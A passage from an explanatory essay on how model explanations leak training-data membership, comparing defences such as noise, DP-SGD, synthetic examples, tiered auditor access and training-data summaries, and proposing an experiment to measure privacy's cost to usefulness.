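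That headline result varies a lot across explanation methods and datasets. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members, the new attack found 43.5% of members from integrated gradients on the traffic signs, compared with 1.7% for Han Liu's 2024 attack. But the older attack did better with SmoothGrad on the images with 100 classes, finding 16.3% of members to the new attack's 6.8%.

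The defences depend on the method. Some methods have settings that a developer can change, so the researchers searched for settings with little leakage. SHAP, for instance, leaked less when it scored a few large regions of the image instead of many small ones. For methods without such settings, they altered the scores in three steps:

1. They limited the most extreme scores, because unusually large ones can give away a training image.
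2. They set very weak scores to zero.
3. They added random noise.

The table shows the share of members the attack found on the images with 10 classes, again with 0.1% of non-members wrongly identified as members. Guessing would find 0.1% of members.

| Method | Default settings | After the changes | With DP-SGD instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 5.2% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
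| Guided Backprop | 10.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report an overall reduction of 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. DP-SGD did about as well for many methods, but lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5% to 10%. DP-SGD hardly helped ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by choosing representative examples from a dataset. This is to be expected under the post-processing rule, because a method that shows real examples uses the data again.

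The 3.3% figure is limited evidence of usefulness, because the researchers measured usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. They also considered a measure closer to faithfulness, but its range varied widely between methods. Stability is desirable, but a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable and leak nothing without explaining anything. Added noise can improve the stability score because it masks the effect of small changes to the image. For most methods, the changes to the explanations did make them more stable. Nobody has tested whether people could still use them to find a fault.

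The size of the leak is uncertain too. When the imitation's members and non-members came from the same source, the attack identified only 0.07% of members from SmoothGrad explanations, which is no better than guessing. That figure rose to 10.4% when the non-members came from a different source, but an attack trained this way might partly learn to recognise an image's source rather than whether the model had trained on it. The attacker's data also overlapped with the target's training data. Removing this overlap cut the figure for LIME from 10.3% to 4.6%, although some other methods leaked slightly more.

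### Why a measured reduction is weaker than a guarantee

If one attack fails, another may still succeed. *The Canary's Echo* (2025), a study of leaks from machine-written text, describes attack-based audits as establishing a lower bound on the risk. Differential privacy gives an upper bound, which also holds for attacks not yet invented.

This difference has already mattered for explanations. LIME and SmoothGrad resisted the attacks by Shokri's team, but Liu's team later found another way to exploit them. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar failure in MemGuard, a defence that disguises a model's confidence scores. It left explanations unprotected, so attacks that used them still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885.

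DeepLeak is especially vulnerable to this problem because the researchers chose the settings that did best against their own attack, and a different attack might extract information that those settings don't protect. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that their defences offer no formal guarantee, and present them as a complement to differential privacy.

A privacy guarantee can also be too weak to protect people much. The DP-SGD models in the DeepLeak comparison had privacy parameters of 8 to 10. With a parameter of 8, a result can be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's record in the training data as without it. This doesn't rule out an attack that finds nearly every member while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the guarantee allows, but then the evidence for safety comes from testing, as it does for DeepLeak. A company that advertises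 differential privacy should therefore publish the parameter.

### Showing invented people instead of real ones

Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They describe explanations by example as natural for people but a danger to privacy, and say that ordinary users struggle with feature scores. One compromise is to show synthetic examples, which a program generates to resemble the real data. The lender could show an applicant three invented borrowers who defaulted.

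*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) warns that synthetic data isn't automatically private. A program that learns from real records can memorise and reproduce some of them. Unusual people are the hardest to protect. If a dataset about wealth contains a multi-billionaire, the synthetic version must either misrepresent the very rich or reveal something about that person. Comparing the synthetic records with the real ones can't prove they are safe, because differential privacy is a property of the program that generates the data, not of any particular dataset it produces.

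Zhao and Zhang tested whether synthetic images protect the real ones behind them. They trained image models in several ways and measured how often an attack could identify members among the most vulnerable images, for which they used images with wrong labels. Again, the attack wrongly accused 0.1% of non-members:

| How they trained the model | Accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, no protection | 94.8% | 100% |
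| Synthetic images, labelled by a model trained on the real ones | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| Images from a generator adapted to the real ones | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| A small condensed set, started from unrelated pictures | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Real images with DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| Real images with DP-SGD, tuned for privacy | 83.3% | 0.4% |

The condensed set leaked least, but it produced a less accurate model than either version of DP-SGD and took about 40 times as long as ordinary training. Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the synthetic methods offered a better compromise than DP-SGD.

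The leak could not be judged reliably by looking at the images. In the second row, a synthetic image could look nothing like a private one and still get almost the same response from the model that labelled it, and that response passed on what the model had memorised. When the researchers started the condensed set from private images, the attack found only 1.5% of members, but the finished images looked almost identical to the private ones, so anyone who saw them would have seen the private data. This second result matters more for explanations, because an applicant looks at the examples and doesn't train a model on them.

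*When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) describes an attack on models that generate synthetic tables of personal data, using only their output. The attacker requests a large number of synthetic records, groups similar ones together and picks the most central record in each group. These tend to lie close to real records, but a close match doesn't prove that a particular person's record was in the training data. If many people earn 40,000 and have one missed payment, a synthetic borrower with those details would resemble all of them, including any whose records weren't used.

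Text can leak in ways that are even harder to see. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) audits synthetic text by training a second language model on it to pick up faint traces of the original, rather than by looking for copied passages. To avoid putting real people at risk, the method plants invented records in the training data and tests whether those leak.

More simply, an employee of the lender can make up a few fictional applicants without consulting the data, run the model on them and show the results to the real applicant. An example such as "Someone who earns 60,000 and has one missed payment would get this loan" is true of the model and reveals nothing about any past borrower's record beyond what the model itself reveals. Such examples help the applicant understand the model's rule but not judge the evidence for it, because they can't show whether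 real borrowers like these repaid their loans.

### Fuller explanations for auditors

Someone has to judge that evidence, and invented applicants don't help find a mislabelled loan. The usual solution is to give people different levels of access. An applicant gets the notice, while an auditor or developer can see influence scores and real records. The Court of Justice took a similar approach when it sent disputed material to an authority or a court.

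This keeps the most useful explanations away from most attackers, and the auditor gets them without any noise. Oksuz and colleagues list the ordinary security measures it needs: checks on who is asking, only as much access as each job requires, encryption, limits on how long the company keeps reports, and a log of who opened them.

The protection ends when a report leaves the system. An applicant may post their notice online, an auditor may email a file to a colleague, or a thief may copy the whole archive. The company can't take the report back or limit how many calculations an attacker runs on it. Differentially private explanations, by contrast, keep their privacy guarantee even after a theft.

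Query limits may not stop an attacker, who can spread requests over many accounts. Some attacks that use counterfactual explanations also need so few queries that they look like ordinary use.

A company can reduce the danger by having auditors work on its own computers and take away only their conclusions. But even a conclusion can expose someone. The finding that "the model relies heavily on four children, three of whom returned to hospital" would be useful, but it might identify the children in a small town. The company could give the full finding to the developers and tell the public that the model had too few records of young children to be reliable for them.

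### Describing the data without showing it

A company can also describe its training data in general terms, and the law now sometimes requires this. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, roughly how many data points there are, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

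The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Providers name the main large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that supplied most of the text they collected from the web. For most companies, these are the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The template asks for less detail about licensed and other private datasets, partly to protect trade secrets.

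These summaries describe collections, so they pose little risk to individuals. Disputes are mainly about what competitors could learn from them. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to disclose trade secrets, because its choice of datasets is part of what makes its models valuable. Copyright holders complain that the summaries reveal too little, since an author may not be able to tell from a list of domains whether a particular book or article was in the data.

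The summaries are of limited use for explaining a model. Someone who reads that a dataset contains personal information still doesn't know whether it contains theirs, or what the model learned from it. An auditor might notice from a summary that all the loan records came from one wealthy city, which could point to a fault in data collection, but wouldn't learn that clerks had mislabelled some of them. Neither law would cover the lender's scoring formula, although the lender could publish a similar description voluntarily.

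### The case for showing training data

Some researchers think developers of language models should show the training data itself. In 2025, the research institute Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool it built for its own models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, the tool searches trillions of words of training data for passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. It highlights these passages in the answer and lists training documents that contain them.

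The argument for letting people search the training data is that secrecy mostly protects the developer. People who can search the data can check whether a claim came from a reliable page, find out whether the model is copying somebody's work, and look for faults the developer missed. They can also find their own details and ask for them to be removed. On this view, if the data is hidden, the people in it can't find one another, and each of them has to trust the developer.

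OLMoTrace adds fairly little exposure because anyone could already download the data. It can still do some harm, since a quick search makes an embarrassing page much easier to find, and people who posted something years ago may not have expected a model to train on it. A matching document doesn't show why the model gave its answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and Ai2 warns users not to treat the matches as causes.

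The argument is convincing for text that people chose to publish. It doesn't apply to loan records or hospital files, which people gave to an institution for one purpose and which outsiders couldn't otherwise read. The lender could still let past borrowers see their own records and let an auditor search all of them. People therefore disagree partly because they have different kinds of data in mind, and a language model trained on both web pages and private conversations would need different rules for each.

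### How to measure what privacy costs

Existing studies don't show how much making explanations private reduces their usefulness to people. Patel and colleagues measured error, and Ben Hmida and colleagues measured stability, but neither team asked people to use the explanations.

An experiment could train four versions of the same model on one loan dataset, one without privacy protection and three with privacy parameters of 8, 1 and 0.1. For each version, one group of participants would get ordinary explanations and another would get explanations that also protect privacy. The participants would then do the tasks the explanations are meant to help with. Applicants would look for an error in their records and work out what would get them the loan. Developers would search for planted faults, some affecting thousands of borrowers and some affecting ten. Auditors would try to tell acceptable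 models from unacceptable ones. A further group would do the same tasks without explanations, to show how much the ordinary explanations help.

Separate teams would attack each version with and without the explanations, to measure how much leakage the explanations add. The teams should know how the defence works and be able to design new attacks against it, because surviving an old attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend a joint test of everything a service releases, since an attacker can combine an explanation with the model's answer. The test would need enough people to measure rare mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 non-members would produce about one false accusation, so a reliable result would need at least 10,000 non-members.

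The results should be reported separately for each task and each group of borrowers. Protecting privacy would probably have almost no effect on applicants' notices, because they depend on the model and the applicant's own facts. Developers would probably find faults that affect thousands of borrowers but miss those that affect ten. If so, the protection would mainly hinder debugging for small groups, and the organisers could then test how much of that loss a trusted auditor with access to the real records can recover.
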